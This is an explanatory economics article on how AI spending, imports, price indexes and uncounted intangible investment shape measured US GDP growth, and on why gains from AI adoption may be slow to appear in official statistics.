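Suppose a US distributor imports an AI chip for $27,000 in March, stores it, and sells it in May for $30,000 to a company that installs it in a data centre.

| | Equipment investment | Inventories | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter: the chip arrives | 0 | +$27,000 | +$27,000 | 0 |
| Second quarter: the company installs it | +$30,000 | −$27,000 | 0 | +$3,000 |

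Unsold stock counts as investment, so when a distributor imports a chip for $27,000 and stores it, the increase in inventories offsets the import and GDP does not change. If the distributor sells the chip to a business for $30,000 in the next quarter, equipment investment rises by $30,000 and inventories fall by $27,000. GDP rises by the $3,000 difference, which is the distributor's margin.

The chip's contribution may be larger, because an American company probably designed it. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, a Taiwanese factory makes them, and a server maker may fit them into racks in Mexico. If $20,000 of the $27,000 import price pays Nvidia for the design, that money is US income and should be counted in GDP as an export, which would raise the chip's contribution from $3,000 to $23,000. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* warns that the statistics may not capture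 all of this income. Statisticians may also misclassify some AI servers as inputs that a business uses up. They would then subtract the import without adding any investment, and measured GDP would fall.

Any error in the import figures also distorts estimated GDP growth. BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 1.6% to 2.1%, mainly because it had overestimated imports, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

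A larger share of the spending stays in the country for a whole data centre than for its computing equipment alone. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, of which $650 million buys servers and networking equipment and $350 million pays for the building, power and cooling. Foreign suppliers provide $520 million of the computing equipment and $50 million of the rest. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $570 million, so GDP rises by $430 million, spread over the quarters in which the builders work and the servers arrive. Companies include land in their capital spending, but it adds nothing to GDP because selling a plot doesn't produce anything.

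If the company builds one such data centre every year, it adds $430 million to GDP each year but adds to growth only in the first. To add to growth again, it has to build more than it did the year before, so even very large spending can contribute nothing to growth once it levels off.

### Where AI spending appears

The national accounts classify investment by type of asset, not by how the buyer uses it. A server counts as computer equipment whether it runs a language model or a payroll system, so there is no separate line for AI. Most AI spending falls under four headings that also cover many other kinds of investment.

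| Line in the accounts | AI spending in it | Other spending in it |
|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | Servers, AI chips, networking gear | Office computers, photocopiers, medical instruments |
| Software | AI products that firms license or write | All other business software |
| Structures | Data centres, power facilities | Offices, factories, ordinary grid work |
| Research and development | Designing chips, training new models | Drug trials, car design |

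The accounts group software and research together as intellectual property. Company reports are little help in separating out AI, because the same firm may sell advertising, cloud storage and AI from the same buildings. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) want statistical agencies to build a satellite account for AI, a separate set of tables that regroups existing figures around one activity. BEA already publishes one for tourism. Until then, economists have to choose which lines of the existing accounts to add up.

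### How much the boom has added to growth

A component's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its real growth rate. If information processing equipment were 2% of GDP and grew by 30%, it would add 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth.

Soto and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, add up the contributions of software, computers, data centres and power facilities, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because some of those imports are laptops for households, they scale the subtraction down, using the share of capital goods in US trade in capital and consumer goods. They estimate that AI spending added about 1.18 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 0.73 after subtracting 0.45 for imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The figures they had showed the economy growing by 2.1% that quarter.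 BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists a later figure of 2.5%.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, by contrast, AI spending added 0.75 points before imports are subtracted and only 0.14 after. Yet investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 36.1% that quarter, according to an early figure in *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) from FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Companies were installing equipment quickly, but foreign factories had made most of it.

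The estimate could be too high because its power category includes grid work unrelated to AI and its software category includes every kind of program. It could also be too low because Soto and colleagues leave out research and communications equipment.

The St. Louis Fed's estimate is broader. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) count all information processing equipment, software, research and data centres, and do not deduct imports. According to a summary by Peer Labs (2026), these categories contributed an average of 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Growth averaged about 2.5% over those three quarters, so they accounted for nearly two-fifths of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* subtracts technology imports and attributes about a fifth of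 growth in the same period to technology investment.

*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), from the Dutch bank ING, estimates AI's share of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 under three definitions of AI spending. All information processing equipment, software and data centres together accounted for 50.2% of growth. Limiting the equipment to computers reduces the share to 44%, and deducting net imports of computers and semiconductors reduces it to 36%. Knightley rounds this down to about a third because some of the spending is ordinary business computing.

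| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points | Not estimated |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | First three quarters of 2025 | Above 1 point in the first | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| TD Securities, quoted by TMGM | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.7 points | About −0.6 points |
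| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth, about 0.9 points | 36% of growth, about 0.8 points |

The estimates are fairly close before imports are deducted, and most of the disagreement is about what to deduct. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the investment bank TD Securities and the Federal Reserve economists agree almost exactly on the gross figure but end up about 0.7 points apart. TD Securities subtracts semiconductors as well as computers, and some semiconductors go into cars and other products, or into warehouses. An analyst who subtracts the chip that arrived in March but ignores the rise in inventories will conclude that it lowered GDP by $27,000, when it had no effect. None of the methods that deduct imports appears to allow for inventories, so their results are probably too low when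 inventories are rising and too high when they are falling.

Chip prices have risen sharply, so part of the rise in the dollar value of imports doesn't represent more equipment. Knightley removes the price increase before deducting imports, which makes the deduction smaller and AI's contribution larger.

Stating AI's contribution as a share of growth can be more misleading than stating it in percentage points. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, as Gizmodo (2026) reports. Furman did not deduct imports, and the economy grew by only about 1.6% a year in that half, so a contribution of 1.5 points was enough to give 92%. Estimates that deduct imports are the relevant ones for measuring how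 much more Americans produced. The five quarterly figures from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* and Soto and colleagues average about 0.4 points.

Even a perfect figure would not show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. As Platypus Economics points out, the workers and money would have gone somewhere else, and interest rates might have been lower. There are signs of such crowding out. Knightley reports that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row, up to the first quarter of 2026. But AI also raises spending that the investment lines don't record. Knightley estimates that households spend about $144 billion more a year, around 0.4% of GDP, because their shares have risen since ChatGPT appeared. This is an upper estimate because it attributes the whole rise in household financial wealth to AI.

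Imports would also soften the effect of a fall in investment on GDP. If the company in the earlier example stopped building data centres, its spending would fall by $1 billion a year but GDP by only $430 million, before any effect on the incomes of its builders and suppliers. Knightley argued similarly in Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) that slower technology investment would reduce the drag from trade and so "wouldn't be a disaster".

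### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's first estimate for July to September 2026 was growth of 3.4%. Investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, software investment at 9.6% and research at 7.5%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Four weeks later BEA raised overall growth to 4.3%. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) gives the contributions to the new figure:

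| Component | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | +2.78 |
| Fixed investment, including housing | +2.10 |
| Change in inventories | +1.64 |
| Government | +0.97 |
| Exports | −0.6 |
| Imports | −2.6 |
| **GDP** | **+4.3** |

The imports line subtracts only foreign goods that the other lines already include. Real imports grew at an annual rate of 19.7%, mostly because of chips and related products, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. In the first estimate, wholesalers and manufacturers added most to inventories. Some of that stock may have been imported computing equipment awaiting installation. If so, part of the 1.64 and part of the 2.6 cancel out. Investment in information processing equipment grew about as fast as in the fourth quarter of 2025, when imports offset four-fifths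 of AI's contribution. The net contribution was therefore probably again much smaller than the gross one.

Software led the revision to investment, mainly because of new price data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, The Rio Times reports. In the new estimate, intellectual property investment grew at 13.6%, and software contributed 8.9 percentage points of that growth. If software makes up about half of intellectual property investment, software grew at roughly 18%, nearly twice the rate BEA first reported.

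A revised software price index can raise measured GDP growth without any change in what businesses buy. Suppose business spending on software grows at an annual rate of 12%. If statisticians estimate that software prices are rising at 2%, they divide 1.12 by 1.02 and get real growth of 9.8%. If new data show that prices are falling at 5%, they divide by 0.95 and get 17.9%. With software at 2.5% of GDP, the revision adds 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

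Software has this effect because Americans write most of the software that American firms use. If BEA made a similar correction for imported servers in both the investment and import price indexes, real investment and real imports would rise together, and GDP would hardly change.

BEA raised its estimate of growth in GDP at current prices from 5.6% to 6.2% and lowered its estimate of inflation in the GDP deflator from 2.2% to 1.8%. Higher spending therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the 0.9-point upward revision to real GDP growth, and lower inflation for the rest. Freedom Bunker exaggerates in attributing almost all of the extra spending to AI, because consumer spending explains about 0.3 points of the revision, and that increase was largely in medicines, recreational goods and petrol.

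Real gross domestic income, which comes from the income side of the accounts, grew by 4.4%. This only partly supports the higher figure, because BEA also uses the GDP deflator to convert income into real terms. The income figure is a useful check on the dollar amounts but not on software prices.

Measured software prices were falling while computer prices were rising. The National Memo reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades before the AI boom. If prices rise that much over a year, a company that spends 50% more gets only about 33% more equipment. The 84% rise in the big technology companies' capital spending over the previous year therefore overstates how much more equipment they received.

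The accounts could also understate real investment. A faster chip at the same price makes computing power cheaper, and statisticians have to estimate by how much. If they miss part of the improvement, they record too much inflation and too little real investment. For imported chips, however, they would usually understate real imports too, with little effect on GDP.

### Spending on AI and output from AI

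The accounts value a new data centre at what it cost to build, so its construction adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it. GDP is also measured without deducting wear, so servers that replace worn-out ones count in full.

The national accounts classify spending on AI by who buys it and what it is for. A person's ChatGPT subscription is consumption, a government department's AI use is government spending, and a foreign firm's payment for computing in a US data centre is an export. If a US carmaker buys the same service, the purchase is an input, like tyres, and GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more or better cars. If OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model, the rent counts as research investment. Some of the cloud companies' AI sales are therefore part of the building boom rather than evidence that other people are using AI.

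Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of GDP. Consumers buy little of it directly. Bank data that Knightley cites suggest that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. Exports of computer services, which also include ordinary cloud computing, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% from a year earlier.

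*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* predicts that output will soon catch up with spending. A rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Cloud companies advertise such racks for $6.6–10.1 million a year, and running one costs about $0.2 million. If data centres are full and sell mainly to final users, a year's sales would be about as large as the original investment, and GDP would rise by a similar amount within months.

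A typical payback of one year looks too optimistic. Large customers negotiate discounts from advertised prices, and nobody knows what share of AI services goes to final users rather than to businesses. Amazon's results also point to a slower payback. Its cloud revenue between July and September 2026 was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or $52 billion at an annual rate. The cloud division received about two-thirds of Amazon's capital spending in those months, a share worth more than $200 billion at an annual rate. Some of the equipment was not yet running, but the gap is far too wide for a one-year payback to be typical.

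Growth in the technology industries is better evidence of production than investment spending is, because it measures the value these industries add to the inputs they buy. By this measure, they contributed 0.5 percentage points to economic growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than the spending method gives after subtracting imports. But the figures cover all computing, and much of the growth was in computer systems design, which firms may be buying because they are still installing AI.

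If AI were already raising output across the economy, the effect would be clearest in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compared labour productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but that group had a similar lead before the boom. A widening lead could be an early sign of gains from using AI, but as of July 2026 they had not found one.

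## Why might large gains be slow to show in output figures?

Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, but the benefits of using it appear only when other firms produce more, or produce the same amount with less. Several things could delay or hide those benefits. Firms take years to adopt a new technology, and statisticians don't count some of what firms build in the process. The price of a given AI ability is also falling so fast that spending is a poor guide to how much AI people use. And some of the work AI does never leads to a sale.

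### Electric motors in factories

Electric light bulbs existed by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

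A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned belts throughout the building at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around the engine. When they first went electric, they usually replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that factories began giving each machine its own motor only in the 1920s. This saved energy, but *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that the larger benefit was more output from the same workers and capital.

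David argued that the gains took a long time because tearing down a serviceable plant built for steam or water power didn't pay. The gains came only as those plants wore out.

Computers followed a similar path. In 1987, roughly two decades after firms began using computers widely, the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The American productivity boom came in the late 1990s.

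Two cases don't establish a general rule, and both technologies required customers to buy and install equipment. A firm can start using a language model the day it decides to, over its existing internet connection.

### How far AI has spread

In the Census Bureau's latest biweekly survey of American businesses, 25.0% of establishments had used AI recently and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Among computing and publishing firms, it was above 60%.

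AI use differs widely between industries, and the differences are fairly stable. In early May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Changes in the wording of the U.S. Census Bureau's survey make the trend in AI use harder to follow. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used in any business function, which produced much higher figures. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) plotted the results from between the two changes, when use at firms with 250 or more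 staff rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

Other sources give higher figures because they count different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a financial technology company, paid an AI company in September 2026. Ramp's figure leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI.

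None of these figures measures how much work AI does, and that amount looks small. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a report on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) similarly write that organisations are still trying to capture more of the benefits their workers get from using AI individually.

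Slow adoption is therefore the best-supported explanation for why AI has had so little visible effect on output. If nine in ten firms have seen no gain, even accurate output figures could show only a small one.

Forecasts of a long transition assume gradual change. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise productivity by 15% over about ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). That is about 1.4% a year. But the gains may not arrive evenly. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, a large part of the gain could arrive in a year when output is falling for other reasons, and the recession could hide it for several quarters.

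### Could agents spread faster?

An AI agent can use a firm's existing software and fill in the same forms as an employee, so the firm can adopt it without scrapping plant that still works. That removes the obstacle David thought most important in slowing the adoption of electricity.

Giving an employee's work to an agent in an unchanged process is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the rest of the factory as it was. An insurer whose agent completes claim forms in minutes may still have one person read every form and another approve it. The larger gain comes from redesigning the process so that most claims need neither person, which requires deciding who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. New firms can organise themselves around agents from the start, much as new factories could put a motor on each machine. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use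 of AI at younger firms.

Agents are spreading quickly among large companies. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The shares are lower within any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Respondents came from 97 countries and were not a random sample of firms, so the change over the year is more informative than the level.

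Small businesses mostly use AI as an assistant. In a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos, only 6% of AI users at small firms said they automated work with minimal human involvement, according to MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*.

To reach a third of work tasks by the end of 2029, AI would have to spread roughly three to four times as fast as electric motors did in factories. Motors' share of factory power rose from about 5% to 50% in some twenty years. On an S-shaped curve with the same slope, AI would take about 14 years to go from 5.7% of work tasks, Benjamin Todd's figure for the end of 2025, to a third. Even that comparison is generous to AI, because people who use it for a task often still do much of the task themselves.

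AI is already spreading that fast, measured by the number of users. AI use among large firms in the Census survey rose from 30% to 41% in eight months, a rise that would take about three years at the pace of electric motors. But the number of users can grow much faster than the amount of work AI does, as the executives' 1.5 hours a week show. Agents will probably shorten the delay considerably for work done on computers, but they will do less to shorten the time firms need to redesign their processes.

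### Investment that statisticians don't count

When firms redesign a process, they spend money on training staff, rewriting procedures, tidying up records and building software habits that will last for years. Economists call the resulting assets intangible. The national accounts record the spending but only some of the assets, including software and research but not a reorganised claims department.

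*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how uncounted assets distort measured productivity. While firms are building these assets, they look less productive than they are, because their employees spend time on work that doesn't yet lead to sales. Later the assets help produce goods that statisticians count, and firms look more productive than they are. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

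Suppose that in 2027 ten of the 100 workers in the invented country stop making things to sell and spend the year reorganising their firms around AI. Their usual work is worth what they are paid, an average of $60,000 a year, so sales fall by $600,000. From 2028 they return to their usual jobs, and the new processes add $150,000 of output a year.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
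| Output that statisticians count | $10.0 million | $9.4 million | $10.15 million | $10.15 million |
| Uncounted reorganisation | 0 | $0.6 million | 0 | 0 |
| Everything the country produced | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.15 million | $10.15 million |
| Measured productivity growth | – | −6.0% | +8.0% | 0 |
| Growth in everything produced | – | 0 | +1.5% | 0 |

The statistics show a slump followed by a boom, but the country really had one flat year and a small improvement. By 2028, measured TFP is still 1.5% too high because statisticians don't know about the asset that cost $600,000, so they attribute the extra $150,000 it returns to greater efficiency.

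Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduce the error to a formula:

TFP growth missed = uncounted investment per dollar of counted investment × counted investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

When investment in unmeasured assets grows faster than the stock of those assets, measured growth is too low. When that investment levels off while the stock is still growing, measured growth is too high. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep investing heavily in unmeasured assets.

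Goldman Sachs puts the increase in American investment in AI hardware since 2022 at 2.1% of GDP. If firms spend one uncounted dollar on reorganisation for every counted dollar of AI investment, and that investment is growing 20 percentage points a year faster than the stock, the formula gives 1 × 0.021 × 0.20, or about 0.4 percentage points of missed growth a year. If firms spend three uncounted dollars, it gives 1.3 points.

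#### How large is the hidden investment?

Uncounted assets can't be observed directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from share prices. If investors value a company at more than the cost of the assets on its books, the excess should reflect uncounted assets. Using data on listed American companies since 1961, they found that each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $1.90 to $3.00 of market value, depending on the method.

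They also asked whether AI could explain slow growth in the 2010s. The economy grew by 2.17% a year between 2010 and 2017, compared with 2.72% between 2000 and 2007, and the difference came to $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies had invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so each dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment alongside it to explain the gap. That was plausible, since an earlier study had found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with almost $12 of market value. But AI spending had been much smaller a few years before, so AI couldn't explain most of the slowdown.

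Software offers better evidence because firms have been buying it for much longer. After allowing for uncounted assets linked to research, software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of TFP was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures understated annual TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over that period. An error of that size matters when productivity growth is 1% or 2%, but it couldn't hide growth of 10%.

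Estimating a company's hidden assets from its share price works only if the price is right. Investors can also value a company above its measured assets because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic. If AI companies' share prices in 2026 are a bubble, this method would count the excess as a huge stock of hidden assets.

The early computer studies matched each company's own computers with its market value. Most AI hardware, however, now belongs to a few cloud companies, while the customers who rent it do the reorganising. Counted investment could therefore surge with little reorganisation, and the one-to-one ratio assumed above could be far too high. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study use AI for an hour and a half a week, which suggests that their companies are not in the middle of an expensive reorganisation.

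The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because the slow growth it predicts at first would also occur if AI were disappointing. The two explanations give different predictions only later, when measured productivity should overshoot if the J-curve is right.

### When the price of an ability collapses

Real output is spending divided by a price index, so measured growth in AI output depends almost entirely on how fast its price is falling.

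Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey tried to measure this in *Measuring the AI Economy* (May 2026). McKelvey is at the Bank of Canada. Korinek is at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, and also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company. According to the paper, he did this work in his university and Peterson Institute roles.

They began with the electricity that American data centres use for AI. From the types of chips in the data centres and the power each draws, they estimated how many hours the chips ran, then multiplied those hours by each chip's rental price. This gave $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assumed that half of it went on running models for users and half on training and research, because AI companies publish very little about the split.

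They then estimated AI's contribution as if every data centre and laboratory stood on a separate island that trades with everyone else. The island sells AI services, which they valued at one and a half times the cost of the computing behind them, and invests in new models. It buys electricity and human labour. For 2025, that is:

AI GDP = $164 billion of services + $110 billion of training − $12 billion of electricity − $11 billion of labour = $251 billion

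Finally, Korinek and McKelvey adjusted for quality. They used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, to track the cheapest price at each level of performance on standard tests. That price fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a whole answer of a given quality fell by only 94% a year, to a sixteenth of its earlier level. For training, they used an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year.

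Spending on running models grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much, so the amount bought grew nearly 39-fold. Training grew about ninefold. Combining running and training, Korinek and McKelvey found that quality-adjusted AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
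| Computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| AI GDP in current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP in 2023 prices, adjusted for quality | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

In the bottom row, AI's output in 2025 is roughly the size of the entire US economy. Korinek and McKelvey describe their figures as growth in productive capacity, which may or may not bring people proportional gains. The 2025 figure can't be a measure of what AI was worth to anyone, and they don't present it as one.

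#### Capacity and benefit

Suppose a law office pays $1 each for 1,000 summaries of old contracts. A year later, summaries of the same quality cost 6 cents, and the office still spends $1,000, which now buys about 16,700. Valued at last year's price, the office's use of AI has grown from $1,000 to $16,700. But the office didn't buy the extra summaries before because most of them weren't worth $1 to it. If it would spend $1,000 at any price, the fall in price is worth about $2,800 to it, less than a fifth of the $15,700 growth in quality-adjusted output.

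The Conversable Economist argues that quality adjustment starts from what producers supply, while more speed or power may be worth little to users beyond some level. Korinek and McKelvey add that people often use a powerful model for a simple task, and that high test scores have only recently begun to translate into wide usefulness. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It* describes this as a gap between capacity and realisation.

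Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality improvement in AI would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if all of it had gone directly into final goods. They call this an upper bound, and the true figure is probably far lower because businesses buy much of the AI as an input. If statisticians understate how much AI a bank uses, they misjudge how productive the bank is compared with its supplier, but total GDP hardly changes.

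Using the wrong price for something households buy, firms invest in or the country exports distorts measured GDP growth. Official statisticians would consider a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year extreme even in fast-moving industries, so they are unlikely to record one of 94%. Horwich (2026), in the August Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that official software prices had been flat or rising since generative AI appeared, though AI writes a lot of code. Part of the rise came from memory sticks, which the consumer figures counted as software and which had become more expensive because data centres were buying so much memory. The new price data behind the upward revision to third-quarter GDP show that such errors can be large enough to notice, and that statisticians can correct them.

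Experience suggests that pricing errors alone won't hide a boom. Economists looked hard for missing growth from the internet and faster chips, and concluded that it was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, and don't claim that the errors for AI are large enough today to change headline figures much.

One argument is that AI's effect on GDP could later differ from that of earlier computing technology, because AI can replace workers. Faster chips and free websites still needed a person's time to be useful, which limited the gains. If AI does the work itself, buyers will compare its price with a worker's wage rather than the price of last year's model. Its price could then stop falling, or even rise, and growth in AI capacity would show up in GDP, perhaps suddenly.

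The price of AI would hold up only if computing were scarce, as memory and chip packaging are in 2026. If computing became plentiful, competing AI companies would undercut each other until prices approached the cost of running the models, however high wages were. AI's own share of GDP could then stay small, and the gains would appear in the extra output of the people and firms using it.

### Work that never leads to a sale

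In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect official statistics to show AI's transformation of the economy only after long delays, because statisticians must first update their classifications and surveys. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the common rulebook that countries follow, lists AI as a distinct type of software and counts data as an asset. Coyle and Poquiz welcome both changes as small steps.

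Data, the new asset, are hard to value. The rulebook's working group recommends adding up what they cost to produce. But AI is making data much cheaper to process, and data can become more valuable to a company as its models improve, so the measured value could fall while the value to the company rises.

Much AI use involves no payment. In May 2025, about 15.5 million people paid for ChatGPT's standard plan, out of some 400 million who used it each week. Coyle and Poquiz calculate that around 97% of users did not contribute directly to measured output. Software companies also add AI to programs such as Microsoft Office. Statisticians should treat this as a quality improvement and lower the price index to match, but they have no agreed way to measure the improvement.

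When firms use AI to improve their own operations, the benefit appears only as TFP. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of Qantas, which uses AI to plan flight routes and save fuel. The airline's costs fall, but nothing in the accounts links the saving to AI, so it is hard to credit AI with the gain. GDP still includes the gain, because Qantas buys less fuel and its value added rises.

AI can also reduce measured output while making people better off. Suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts a year for households, spending ten hours on each at $400 an hour, and earns $400,000. With AI, each contract takes two hours, and revenue falls to $80,000. If statisticians track the price of a contract, they see an 80% drop and conclude that real output is unchanged. If they track the hourly rate, which is still $400, they record an 80% fall in real output, although clients received the same contracts.

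Economists call such changes output-saving. The loss is usually temporary for the economy as a whole, because clients can spend the $320,000 they saved and the lawyers can do other work. Some of it may be permanent, as when a person asks a chatbot about a rash instead of paying a clinic and the medical service no longer counts in GDP.

Time savings can be missing from output figures in a similar way. In the survey of small businesses, 59% of workers who saved time with AI put it into more or better work, but 28% used it to avoid overtime, and 23% took breaks or dealt with personal matters. The last two uses benefited workers, but those benefits won't appear in output, or in productivity if recorded hours didn't change.

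Output figures probably miss the most in public services. Most of these services aren't sold, so statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. If a benefits office uses AI to make better decisions with the same staff, recorded output doesn't change. If it handles the same number of cases with fewer staff, recorded output can fall.

### Separate accounts for AI

Korinek and McKelvey want agencies to start work now on their proposed satellite account for AI, before the gap in measurement affects policy. Research spending was counted as investment only decades after this was first proposed, and there may be less time to make the change for AI. The account could include spending on computing, the amount of computing and a quality-adjusted index. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It* proposes publishing these as ranges, which seems sensible because half the calculation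 depends on an assumed split between training and use.

Coyle and Poquiz would start by using tax or payment records to find out what firms buy. They would also ask AI companies to share what people use their models for, and survey people more often about how they spend their time at work. In the United States, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* asks the Census Bureau to add a question about AI spending to its main annual business survey. The bureau had planned to remove a question about software spending.

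In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Ron Jarmin argues that statisticians are better equipped now than they were in 1999, during the internet boom, because they have richer records on firms and workers and several surveys include questions about AI. These data would help economists see which industries were using AI and how heavily, and so judge whether AI had caused a rise in GDP, but they would not change the GDP figures themselves.

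### If AI did a third of all work

Once AI was doing a third of paid work, slow adoption couldn't keep the gains out of output figures, because adoption would already have happened. The other causes of delay would still apply, but they would probably affect only a small part of the gains.

Under the weak-links formula, making that work free raises output by 25% or 8%, depending on the elasticity of substitution. For uncounted investment to hide the whole 25%, firms would have to devote a fifth of their output to reorganisation, slightly more than all private investment in the United States. Hiding the 8% would take about 7% of output, which is conceivable for a year or two. If firms devoted 5% of output to reorganisation at the peak, a true gain of 25% would appear as 19%, and the rest would show up later.

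The 2,000% figure overstates how much falling AI prices would matter, because most of that AI would be an input to other firms, and statisticians already count those firms' sales. Services billed by the hour, such as law and accounting, could still look less productive than they really were, but this would lower measured GDP only where households, governments or foreigners bought the services.

GDP would still not capture productivity gains in public services for as long as statisticians valued those services at cost. Suppose the government of the invented country pays its staff $1 million a year, AI takes over a third of their work, and the people it replaces find private jobs at the same pay. Private output rises by $333,000 and recorded government output falls by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. The country still has the same public services, plus an extra $333,000 of private goods,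 but this gain of more than 3% of GDP would not appear in the official figures.

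## How soon could statisticians tell that growth had changed?

If AI raised annual growth by eight percentage points, a single quarter's figures, published about a month after the quarter ended, would probably show it. A rise of one point could take four years to detect, and possibly nine, because growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter and statisticians revise their first estimates as better data arrive.

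### The release calendar

BEA publishes a first, or "advance", estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second after about 60 days and a third after about 90 (BEA, 2026). It updates the figures again every autumn, and comprehensively about every five years. The advance estimate relies on partial surveys and, where there are no data yet, on projections of past trends. Tax records can take years to arrive.

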